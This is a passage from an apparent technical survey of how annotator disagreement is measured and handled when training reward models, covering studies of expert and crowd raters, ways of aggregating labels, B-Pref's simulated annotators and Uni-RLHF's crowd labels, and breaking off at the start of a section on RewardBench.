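If some items are inherently ambiguous, people should disagree about them however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harm. They recruited 33 computer science students and kept the instructions vague so that personal views would show. Two students judged each item, once by rating its two replies from 1 to 5 and once by comparing them.

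Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students often disagreed about different items in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give a little over 0.1.

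They conclude that disagreement depends more on the question format than on the item. That may be too strong, because with only two annotators per item, one careless answer can make an item look ambiguous. The students were also not very consistent. Preferences derived from their ratings matched their own direct comparisons only 60% of the time. Repeating one format with the same students would show how much overlap to expect when the format stays the same.

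Removing the ambiguous items raised kappa to 0.70 or more, which Dsouza and Kovatchev take as a sign of high-quality data. But removing the items with the most disagreement is bound to raise agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are right.

When language models labelled the same items, in most cases they agreed with one another more than people did. The items they disagreed about were almost entirely different from the ones people disagreed about (the overlap was less than 0.07). The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to current models. Still, disagreement between two AI judges does not necessarily mean that people would disagree.

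### When experts disagree

Hiring experts should reduce disagreement that comes from ignorance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

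The researchers mainly used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. The eight qualities scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor. Annotators disagreed more on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than on replies about ADHD (0.46 points).

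Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, where alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a score of 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues read the negative value as a sign that one expert scored replies high when others scored them low, but a constant difference in strictness can also produce it. If one psychiatrist rates two replies 5 and 4 and another rates them 3 and 2, their scores never match, but both prefer the first reply. Low agreement on ratings is therefore a serious problem for a safety filter with a fixed cutoff, but may matter less for a reward model trained on comparisons. The study did not collect comparisons.

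In interviews, one psychiatrist described looking first for direct harm, another for whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third for cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that further training can't resolve such differences and that an average would represent nobody's clinical judgment. The dispute over reminders supports the point about averaging, since a reply either includes a reminder or doesn't.

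The evidence for a coherent philosophy behind every score is weaker. The interviews took place after the ratings, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations. The paper describes 5 as the best score for every quality, but interprets the third psychiatrist's high harm scores to mean that this psychiatrist saw more harm. If 5 means "best", that psychiatrist saw the least harm in the replies. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't separate lasting differences between raters from inconsistency within one rater.

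### Datasets built to show disagreement

Three psychiatrists can show that experts disagree, but not how opinion varies across a population. Two public datasets take different approaches to that problem.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for PRISM. Participants answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Because participants chose their own topics, PRISM shows what different people ask as well as what they like. But few people judged the same reply, so two groups' ratings may differ because they asked different questions.

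DICES, a 2023 dataset from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, contains many people's judgments of the safety of the same chatbot conversations. One part has 350 conversations, each judged by more than 100 people in the United States. The other has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 judgments from people in the United States and India. These are enough judgments to estimate how opinion divides on a single conversation. Jafari and colleagues report that annotators' demographics systematically predicted disagreement in DICES.

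Demographic group averages predict individual annotators' judgments poorly. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. They also cite studies in which demographic information explained little or barely improved predictions, especially on less socially charged tasks.

### From group differences to trained models

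Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied how groups differ in their ratings and how training on those ratings affects models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 prompts and replies all concerned gender, and the replies came from a small model without safety training.

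The table shows the statistically significant differences. An odds ratio below 1 means the group was less likely to agree with the statement. The last column converts each ratio into a rough probability.

| Group | Compared with | Statement | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | The reply is toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | The reply is stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
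| Conservatives | Liberals | The reply is sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | The reply is emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | The reply is sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black participants | White participants | The reply is emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | The reply is helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated replies "18% less toxic", which is a difference in odds. The gap in the table is about five percentage points. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so group membership explains only part of the disagreement.

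The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data, mostly with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time across toxicity and emotional awareness. The results therefore measure toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, with only a small human check.

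Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The differences are small but statistically significant.

The way the researchers prepared the data had a larger effect:

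| Toxicity ratings used for training | Labels available | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | 5,475 | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to "agree" or "disagree" | Fewer, because neutral ratings were dropped | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each reply | 1,761 | −0.158 |
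| One randomly chosen rating for each reply | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the most common one, which they see as evidence for preserving disagreement. But averaging, which reduces disagreement to a single number, worked nearly as well, so the gap more likely comes from a problem with majority voting on a five-point scale. Each reply had about three raters. If they chose 2, 4 and 5, for example, there was no majority, and the researchers picked one of the ratings at random. This may be why the majority labels did little better than a randomly chosen rating.

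Unanimous labels did worst, but there were very few of them. The comparison of scales is also limited, because everyone used the five-point scale and the researchers shortened it afterwards. The experiment therefore measures the loss from discarding detail, not the effect of asking a simpler question.

Three raters per reply is also too few to compare groups on the same material. The 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings for each quality, or about two for every five replies, so most replies had no Black rater. The models for different groups must therefore have been trained partly on different replies. Since every prompt concerned gender, the group differences may not hold for other topics.

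A final experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several outputs for the same prompt relative to one another.

Lower toxicity is a useful result, but the measure applies one standard to everybody, so it doesn't test whether a model represents different people's views. Ali and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they conclude that inclusive methods improve safety.

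### Five ways to train on a split vote

If seven of ten annotators prefer the letter to the landlord and three prefer the advice to see a lawyer, designers have several options.

| Method | What the reward model learns | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The letter is better | Independent mistakes | A 7–3 vote looks the same as 10–0 |
| Weighted vote | The reply that the more reliable annotators chose is better | Differences in expertise | Treating dissent as unreliability |
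| Dropping the pair | Nothing | Unclear or broken items | Losing hard but useful cases |
| Soft label | There is a 70% chance of preferring the letter | Differences in taste | Misjudging the split when there are few votes |
| Annotator or group models | How each person or group would choose | Lasting differences in taste or values | High data needs, and somebody still has to combine the predictions |

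**Weighted votes.** A majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time.

Designers rarely know these accuracy rates, but they can estimate them. Xu and Jurgens trace the standard approach to Dawid and Skene's work in 1979. A program first estimates the correct answers, for example by majority vote, and measures how often each annotator agrees with those estimates. It then gives more weight to the annotators who agree more often, updates the estimates, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

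In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied a related method to simulated walking and running robots. The method weights each annotator's vote using patterns of agreement between annotators. They tested it with simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, most of whom made errors 15–40% of the time. It usually trained better agents than majority voting, especially when some annotators were much more accurate than others.

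These methods assume there is a right answer and that most annotators are trying to find it. Among the three psychiatrists, a weighted vote would tend to give less weight to whoever disagreed most with the other two, even if their view was equally defensible. Chhan and colleagues suggest that designers could also use the pattern of weights to identify a minority with a different goal and treat it separately.

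**Dropping contested pairs.** HelpSteer3-Preference removes items on which annotators differ too widely. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early test of this idea with OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, using four different sets: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random.

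The spread gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set gave the least accurate. The spread also did best when the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarising model, though they judged its summaries by word overlap with reference texts, not by human preference. The random set was similar to the spread, so the result mainly supports keeping the natural mixture.

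The results on separate qualities were mixed. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries:

| Training set | Correlation with coherence | Correlation with factual consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

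Reward models learned factual consistency much better from the high-agreement set than from the set spread across agreement levels, perhaps because people tend to agree about obvious factual errors. Choosing items by agreement can therefore change which qualities a reward model scores highly, as well as how accurate it is.

Later experiments mostly filter pairs by a model's scores instead of by human disagreement. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), removing pairs whose labels conflicted with a separate reward model improved DPO results on almost all benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no gain from adding 12 million unchecked pairs but steady gains from adding checked ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that 5,000 pairs with large score differences trained a better model than 5,000 with small differences, but it also cites evidence that removing the difficult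 pairs can do harm. These results support removing labels that are probably wrong, but they don't show that designers should remove every pair on which people disagree.

**Soft labels.** A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each reply:

loss = −(share for A × ln P(A preferred) + share for B × ln P(B preferred))

The loss is lowest at the same score difference as when the model trains on every vote separately. A tie can count as half a vote for each side, as in the version of MultiPref that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses. With two votes for A, one for B and one tie, A's share is then 62.5%.

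*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels by pointing out that the full set of answers estimates opinion better than any one vote. With few annotators, it may still be a bad estimate. If 70% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time, in which case the soft label will show no disagreement.

Training on individual votes may help. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared soft labels with two methods that show the model one person's label at a time. The individual labels worked better when each image had few votes and equally well when it had many. The experiments were on image recognition, so it's uncertain whether the advantage applies to reward models.

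Training on every annotator's vote doesn't guarantee that a reward model will recognise contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual votes. For MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, training on all votes lowered the average predicted preference for the chosen reply from 79% to 67%. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. The models became less confident in general, but they still predicted similar differences between the two replies in contested and uncontested pairs.

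One alternative to a standard reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range can signal disagreement. Given one contested and one uncontested pair of replies picked at random, it was 16 percentage points more likely than a standard model to identify which pair was contested. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models together so that if 70% of annotators prefer reply A, about 70% of the models do too.

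A model can learn to predict each annotator's answer. One design uses a shared network to read the text and a separate final layer for each annotator. Another represents each annotator's tendencies as a list of numbers, which works better when thousands of annotators each label a few items. Xu and Jurgens report that the designs that work best are often those that allow for differences between annotators but also learn from what annotators have in common.

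Soft labels and annotator-specific models can bring only modest gains. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested both on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. They changed which comments the model judged the same way as annotators, but did less to improve the overall match. Models trained on soft labels were also only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at predicting where annotators would disagree.

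### One answer or several

A single target makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers or check a fact, and when a rule needs to be the same for everyone. If psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is not a professional, reminding half the users would not be a compromise, so the designers have to decide whether to require the reminder and write that decision into the instructions. A single target is also cheaper, and it doesn't require the designers to store personal details about annotators.

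The case for keeping disagreement is strongest where several answers are reasonable, as in the Malaysian study *Hidden Consensus*. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO training on conflicting preferences increasingly favoured the majority's choices, and the scores moved further against the minority's. If both groups judged the same pair, one group has to lose, because a single score per reply can't put A above B and also B above A. Satisfying both groups requires letting the answer depend on the user or offering more than one answer.

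Disagreement can also be useful when designers want a single policy. Jafari and colleagues recommend using it to decide which cases need human review or more cautious behaviour. If annotators are divided because a prompt is unclear, the best reply may be a clarifying question, which neither of the replies they compared contained.

Designers can decide how to handle disagreement after collecting the data if they store each person's vote. Storing the votes costs almost nothing, and they can't be recovered later from a majority label. For general training, individual votes are a reasonable default because they show how closely annotators were divided without extra modelling. Weighted votes make more sense for factual questions when annotators vary in skill, and separate models are worth the effort only when the system will treat people differently.

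### More items or more annotators

A rough calculation shows why a fixed number of labels is often better used on new pairs than on relabeling old ones. In standard theory, if labels are randomly wrong at a rate e, the number of examples a model needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The table applies this to 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 72% of the time.

| Use of the budget | Pairs labelled | Correct labels | Equivalent number of error-free pairs |
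|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 3,000 | 72% | About 580 |
| Majority of three annotators | 1,000 | 81% | About 380 |

The calculation assumes that errors are random and that new pairs cost nothing to produce. If an expert has to write each prompt, extra votes become better value. Extra votes are also useful for finding systematic differences, which can't be detected with only one label per pair.

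Studies of evaluation give conflicting advice on how many ratings to collect per item because they measure different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of competing systems than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, collecting up to 100 per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

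A study may also need more annotators than it appears to, because judgments aren't independent when the same strict person rates many items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each person's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item for DICES rose from 40 to 100 on one measure.

None of these studies trained a reward model, so they are better guides to building a test set than a training set. For training, a project with 12,000 labels could label 10,000 pairs once and give another 200 pairs to ten annotators each. The shared pairs would show how much annotators disagree overall and which kinds of prompt divide them, but ten votes give only a rough estimate of the split on any one pair. Estimating a 70/30 split to within 10 points takes about 80 people, so it makes sense to use that many only for the few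 questions where the exact balance of opinion will affect a decision.

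## Shared benchmarks for agents that learn from preferences in games and robotics

In games and robotics, researchers mostly avoid disagreement between annotators by having a program choose between clips of the agent's behavior. This program, called a simulated annotator, uses the task's reward formula to add up the reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. The agent learns only from these choices. After training, the researchers use the same formula to measure how well the agent does the task.

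### Why a program answers

Benchmarks use programs in place of human annotators mainly because programs are faster. Suppose a project tests one algorithm on one task, with ten training runs for each of six kinds of annotator and 10,000 comparisons per run. At four seconds per comparison, about what contractors needed in 2017, one person would need about 670 hours to give all 600,000 answers. A program answers almost instantly, and another laboratory can repeat the test with the same annotator.

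For these reasons, Kaufmann and colleagues think simulated feedback should be a core part of any evaluation, but not the whole of it. Simulated feedback doesn't reproduce human annotators' fatigue, distraction, misunderstandings or late answers. In 2017, one contractor disrupted a training run by departing from the usual schedule. Simulation also needs a reward formula, which the tasks RLHF is meant for don't have.

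Some simulations also give the reward model information that people could not supply. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) trained on the exact total reward of each stretch of behaviour, but acknowledges that people find it easier to give comparisons or "good" and "bad" labels. Even when simulations use comparisons, they usually rank clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip. *SP3O* (2026) points out that people also consider the agent's state at the end of a clip.

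A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an agent can do also significantly affect their preferences. For example, someone who doubts that a robot can climb stairs may prefer the clip in which it takes the ramp, whereas a program that adds up rewards doesn't take such beliefs into account.

### B-Pref's simulated annotator

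DERAIL, a benchmark from 2020, tested preference learning on simple diagnostic tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used harder tasks and gave the simulated annotator some human faults. Two of its four tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a simulated body with two or four legs has to walk. The other two come from Meta-World, where a robot arm has to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole.

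The annotator first gives each clip a value and then chooses between them:

value of a clip = sum over its steps of γ^k × reward, where k is the number of steps left in the clip

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

If γ and β are both 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to total reward. Three further settings control mistakes, ties and skipped questions.

| Fault | Setting | Effect |
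|---|---|---|
| Randomness | β = 1 | Close comparisons can go either way; an infinite β always picks the higher value, and a β of 0 is a coin toss |
| Short-sightedness | γ = 0.9 | Reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as reward at the end |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | The program reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the answer |
| Ties | A threshold | If the totals are closer than the threshold, each clip gets half a vote |
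| Skipping | A threshold | If both totals are below the threshold, the program discards the question |

Both thresholds are a tenth of the reward the current policy earns, on average, over the length of a clip. They rise as the agent improves, so a pair with a clear winner early in training can count as a tie later. Lee and colleagues tested a perfect annotator and five others, each with one fault.

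### Two clips of a walking robot

This invented example compares two 50-step clips, the length B-Pref uses for walking. In clip A, the robot walks fairly well for 40 steps, earning 0.5 points per step, then stumbles and earns 0.1 per step for the last ten. In clip B, it earns 0.4 per step for 40 steps and 0.3 per step for the last ten. Clip A totals 21 points and clip B totals 19. The current policy averages 25 points over 50 steps, so the thresholds are 2.5.

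| Annotator | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 21 is more than 19 | A |
| Noisy | 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) | A 88% of the time |
| Mistaken | The right answer, reversed one time in ten | A 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Weighted values of 2.4 for A and 3.3 for B | B |
| With ties | The difference of 2 is below 2.5 | Tie |
| Skipping | At least one total is above 2.5 | A |

The short-sighted annotator always gets this pair wrong because the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight. Unlike the noisy annotator's errors, this one would not average out over more labels.

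The noisy and mistaken annotators look similar here but behave differently when one clip is clearly better. If A were 10 points ahead, the noisy annotator would almost never choose B, but the mistaken one would still choose B one time in ten. The noisy annotator is the easiest imperfect annotator for most reward models to learn from, because it follows the formula they assume.

The noise also varies between tasks. Lee and colleagues adjust the thresholds for ties and skipping to the scale of the rewards, but keep the noisy annotator's β at 1 in every task. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward formulas, which give at most 1 point per step for walking but up to 10 for the robot arm. If two clips' total rewards differ by 2% of the maximum, the difference is 1 point for 50-step walking clips and 5 points for 25-step arm clips. The noisy annotator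 therefore picks the better clip 73% of the time for walking and 99% of the time for the arm.

### How the annotator changed the results

For walking tasks, B-Pref divides the agent's average reward by that of an agent trained directly on the formula, so a score of 1 means that the two did equally well. For arm tasks, it reports how often the agent succeeds. Lee and colleagues ran each test ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, which keeps one lucky or failed run from dominating.

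PrefPPO, one of the two algorithms compared, is an updated version of the 2017 method. The other, PEBBLE, reuses the agent's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE normally begins with a period of free exploration so that the first clips show varied behaviour, but in this comparison both algorithms began that way.

PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially with the robot arm. Lee and colleagues describe no case in which changing the annotator reversed the order of the two algorithms. The annotator mainly affected how well both did. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect annotator and from those that called ties or skipped questions, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Softening the labels slightly to allow for errors brought only marginal gains.

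On the four-legged robot, the simulated annotators that called ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect annotator has to pick a winner even if two clips differ by a hundredth of a point, so a reward model may learn to separate clips that are practically the same. This supports giving people a tie button in such tasks, though a person would apply a threshold for ties less consistently than a program does.

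Choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain also helped on the four-legged robot, while choosing pairs to cover varied behaviour was no better than random selection. The uncertain pairs produced more ties but led to better agents. Asking more questions early or late in training made little difference in most environments.

### Uni-RLHF's platform and crowd

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, set out to replace the program with people. They built an online platform that selects clips, shows them to annotators and stores the answers in a common format. It supports five types of feedback:

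| Type | What the annotator does | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better clip or calls them equal | To train an ordinary reward model |
| Attributes | Says which clip shows more of each quality, such as speed or human-like movement | To train a model that can ask for more or less of each quality |
| Rating | Marks a clip as good, average or bad | To train a reward model that predicts the category |
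| Visual marking | Keeps the objects that matter and removes the rest | To show the policy which parts of the image are important |
| Key moments | Marks moments such as picking up a key | To give the policy intermediate goals |

For the main dataset, Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. Each worker received a description of the task, rules for judging it and five examples with a detailed explanation. The researchers also included some expert-labelled items and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

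The researchers tested these steps on clips of a car turning left. Accuracy improved when workers saw the examples and again when the filter was added, reaching 98% agreement with the experts. Some of that last improvement is automatic, since the filter removes work that disagrees with the experts. The rules also left little to personal judgment. Workers had to prefer a car that reached the finish and reject one that crashed or left the road. Otherwise they chose the faster car, and could call a tie only if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. The labels therefore show how well workers can apply the designers' criteria, and are much weaker evidence of how they would like a car to drive.

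The dataset covers 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps, but a step is only a single moment in a clip. The published list adds up to about 62,000 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 per task. Each comparison has two clips of 40 to 200 steps.

*RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes a similar platform for studying how people give different types of feedback. It also converts them to a common format, but Yuan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet evaluated it in a user study. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes such feedback more generally, treating every answer as a choice from a set of possibilities. In a comparison, the set contains two clips. In a correction, it contains all the ways the annotator could have changed the clip, and the choice implies that the changed version is better. This lets one reward model learn from several formats, though it doesn't show which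 formats people can answer most reliably.

Yuan and colleagues tested comparisons in detail but tested the other types of feedback only briefly or not at all. Feedback that marks key moments looked promising in two mazes. An agent that received these moments as intermediate goals scored 132 instead of 60 in the smaller maze and 151 instead of 97 in the larger one, but each result is an average of only three runs.

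### Human labels against scripts and hand-made rewards

Yuan and colleagues compared sources of reward by training agents only on recordings of behaviour. The reward came from the original hand-made formula, a model trained on scripted labels or a model trained on the crowd's labels. The table shows average scores on nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are three algorithms for learning from recordings. The transformer takes earlier steps into account when it scores a step, while the simple network scores each step separately.

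| Algorithm | Hand-made reward | Scripted labels, simple network | Crowd labels, simple network | Scripted labels, transformer | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, human and scripted labels gave nearly the same results. With TD3BC, scripted labels scored 23 points higher than human labels in the simple network and 8 points lower in the transformer. Testing TD3BC with only one network could therefore have shown a clear advantage for either kind of label, depending on the network.

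Small differences between these scores deserve little weight, because each score is an average of only three runs, and the runs sometimes varied widely. On one walking dataset, the TD3BC agent with crowd labels and the simple network scored 74.5, plus or minus 59. Several figures in the paper's tables also appear more than once, with identical margins of error, for experiments that should have given different results.

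Agents trained with the hand-made reward scored best in all three rows, but the benchmark also uses that reward to score them. The gap between the hand-made reward and crowd labels was much smaller on a set of maze tasks, where IQL scored 57 with the hand-made reward and 56 with crowd labels.

Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones on five Atari games. The difference was well within the variation between runs in Pong, Boxing and Enduro. It was large in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, and fairly large in Qbert. A two-second clip of Breakout may contain few points, so a script that only counts points has little information to judge it by, while a person can see whether the player is about to miss the ball.

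In the driving tasks, agents succeeded 71% of the time on average with crowd labels, 70% with a hand-made reward with eight parts and 63% with scripted labels. Crowd labels had a slightly higher average than the hand-made reward because of the left turn, where agents succeeded 70% of the time with crowd labels and 53% with the hand-made reward. The hand-made reward did better in the other two scenarios.

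The researchers also tested whether choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty helps when people label them. With 100 crowd labels, a hopping robot scored 43 when pairs were chosen at random and 63 when the researchers chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Using a different measure of uncertainty gave almost no gain. The paper also reports three figures for a maze, but two of them are among the repeated ones.

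### Do human departures from the formula act like mistakes?

Other studies also find that simulated and human labels can train similar agents, but not always. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, human labels often trained agents about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels did. Their agent never got past the first level of Qbert with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

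*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimates that human labellers make mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. When the researchers added random errors at that rate to simulated labels, the errors did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, which partly explains the poor results with human labels in that game.

In *MENTOR* (2024), people and a script disagreed on 10–20% of labels, but agents learned at comparable rates from both. The paper concludes that simulated labels could replace human ones in its other experiments. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues were more cautious in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They crowdsourced labels for three tasks in which a simulated body stands, walks or runs. They found that simulated labels were a good substitute in some circumstances, and that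 agents could perform similarly even when the human and simulated labels did not agree strongly.

These findings are hard to reconcile with tests that use B-Pref's mistaken annotator. Cao and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a button with a standard algorithm called MRN. The arm succeeded 16% of the time when the simulated annotator reversed 10% of its answers, and 2% of the time when the annotator reversed 15%. Why would random mistakes do so much more damage than human answers that disagree with the script just as often?

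Differences in tasks and algorithms may be part of the explanation, but the kind of disagreement probably matters too. Cao and colleagues point out that the mistaken annotator mislabels easy and hard comparisons alike, so no reward function can explain its answers. People are more likely to depart from the formula when two clips are close, where a wrong label does little harm. They may also care consistently about something the formula leaves out, which a reward model can learn. If so, reversing labels at random overstates the harm from human errors and misses annotators' consistent biases.

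### When people prefer the clip with the lower score

Cao and colleagues also tested their method with five volunteers, who compared clips of a robot arm opening a window and answered 400 questions in total. The method starts with a rough reward, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. Using the volunteers' answers, an agent learned faster with this method than with PEBBLE.

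The screen showed each clip's total reward, which the volunteers could use if they were unsure. The paper reports an example where most people still chose the clip with the lower total. A clip that earns a high reward can look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't say how often people chose the lower total across the 400 questions, so the example shows only that they can. Displaying the totals probably made such choices rarer.

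This makes agreement with the true reward a doubtful measure of the quality of human labels. Suppose an annotator agrees with the formula on 80 of 100 pairs. The other 20 could all be slips, or they could all be cases where the higher-scoring movement looked awkward. The agreement rate is the same either way, but in the second case removing the annotator would lose useful information. Engineers wrote these formulas to help agents learn, and the formulas may not describe everything people want from a robot.

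The final test has the same weakness. An agent that had learned to open the window smoothly but slowly might lose points for doing what its annotators preferred. One solution is to have people judge the trained agent too. Yuan and colleagues did this on a very small scale after training a walking figure whose movement could be set to be more or less human-like. Five people watched three videos without knowing the settings. All five correctly picked the most human-like walk, and four picked the least human-like one. This is a more direct test than a benchmark score for a quality that has no formula, though it would need many more videos and judges.

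### What papers of 2025 and 2026 use

Recent papers still rely heavily on simulated annotators, and several borrow the annotator faults that B-Pref simulates without using its full set of tests. Cao and colleagues use its noisy and mistaken annotators. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) picks one of the five faults at random for each label, while *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every comparison. Results on robustness to "B-Pref noise" therefore can't be compared directly across these papers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* does report that the noise changed 16% of labels at one level and 28% at the other, which is easier to interpret than a list of settings.

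Both 2026 papers also simulate users who want different things. This improves on *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023), which generated 100 annotators per task by varying B-Pref's settings. Those annotators differed in how random, short-sighted and error-prone they were, but all judged by the same reward formula. Good results with them therefore show that a method can handle unreliable answers, but not that it can handle conflicting values.

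Other recent papers construct labels differently. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) includes comparisons of single actions, with labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes, because labels based on the total reward of short clips don't match human judgments well. An annotator who sees a whole episode doesn't have to guess what would have happened next, but it is harder for the reward model to learn which actions made the episode good. *PRIMT* uses large general-purpose AI models to supply feedback, which reduces the need for human annotators.

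Such studies have usually involved few people. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the studies they surveyed in 2023 generally used fewer than 20 annotators. Yuan and colleagues' crowd of about 100 was an exception, while Cao and colleagues used only five. With five people, researchers can show that a method can work with human answers, but not how much its performance depends on who gives them.

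## Shared benchmarks for the reward models of language models

Researchers have no formula like those used for simulated robots, so they test the reward models of language models on outputs that somebody has already labelled. Each item has a prompt, one output labelled "chosen" and at least one labelled "rejected", and the reward model scores each output separately. In *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched in 2024, an item counts as a win if the reward model gives the chosen output the higher score, and the model's result is its percentage of wins.

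Only the order of the scores counts. If a reward model gives 1.9 to a letter to a landlord with the right deadline and 2.0 to one with the wrong deadline, it gets the item wrong, just as it would if it had given the second letter a 9.

### Where the labels come from

Some labels record what people preferred, and others record which answer was correct. A third kind comes from an AI judge.

| Source of the label | Example | What a high score means | Main weakness |
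|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable correctness | A mathematics problem with a known answer | The reward model recognises right answers | Covers only tasks that have right answers |
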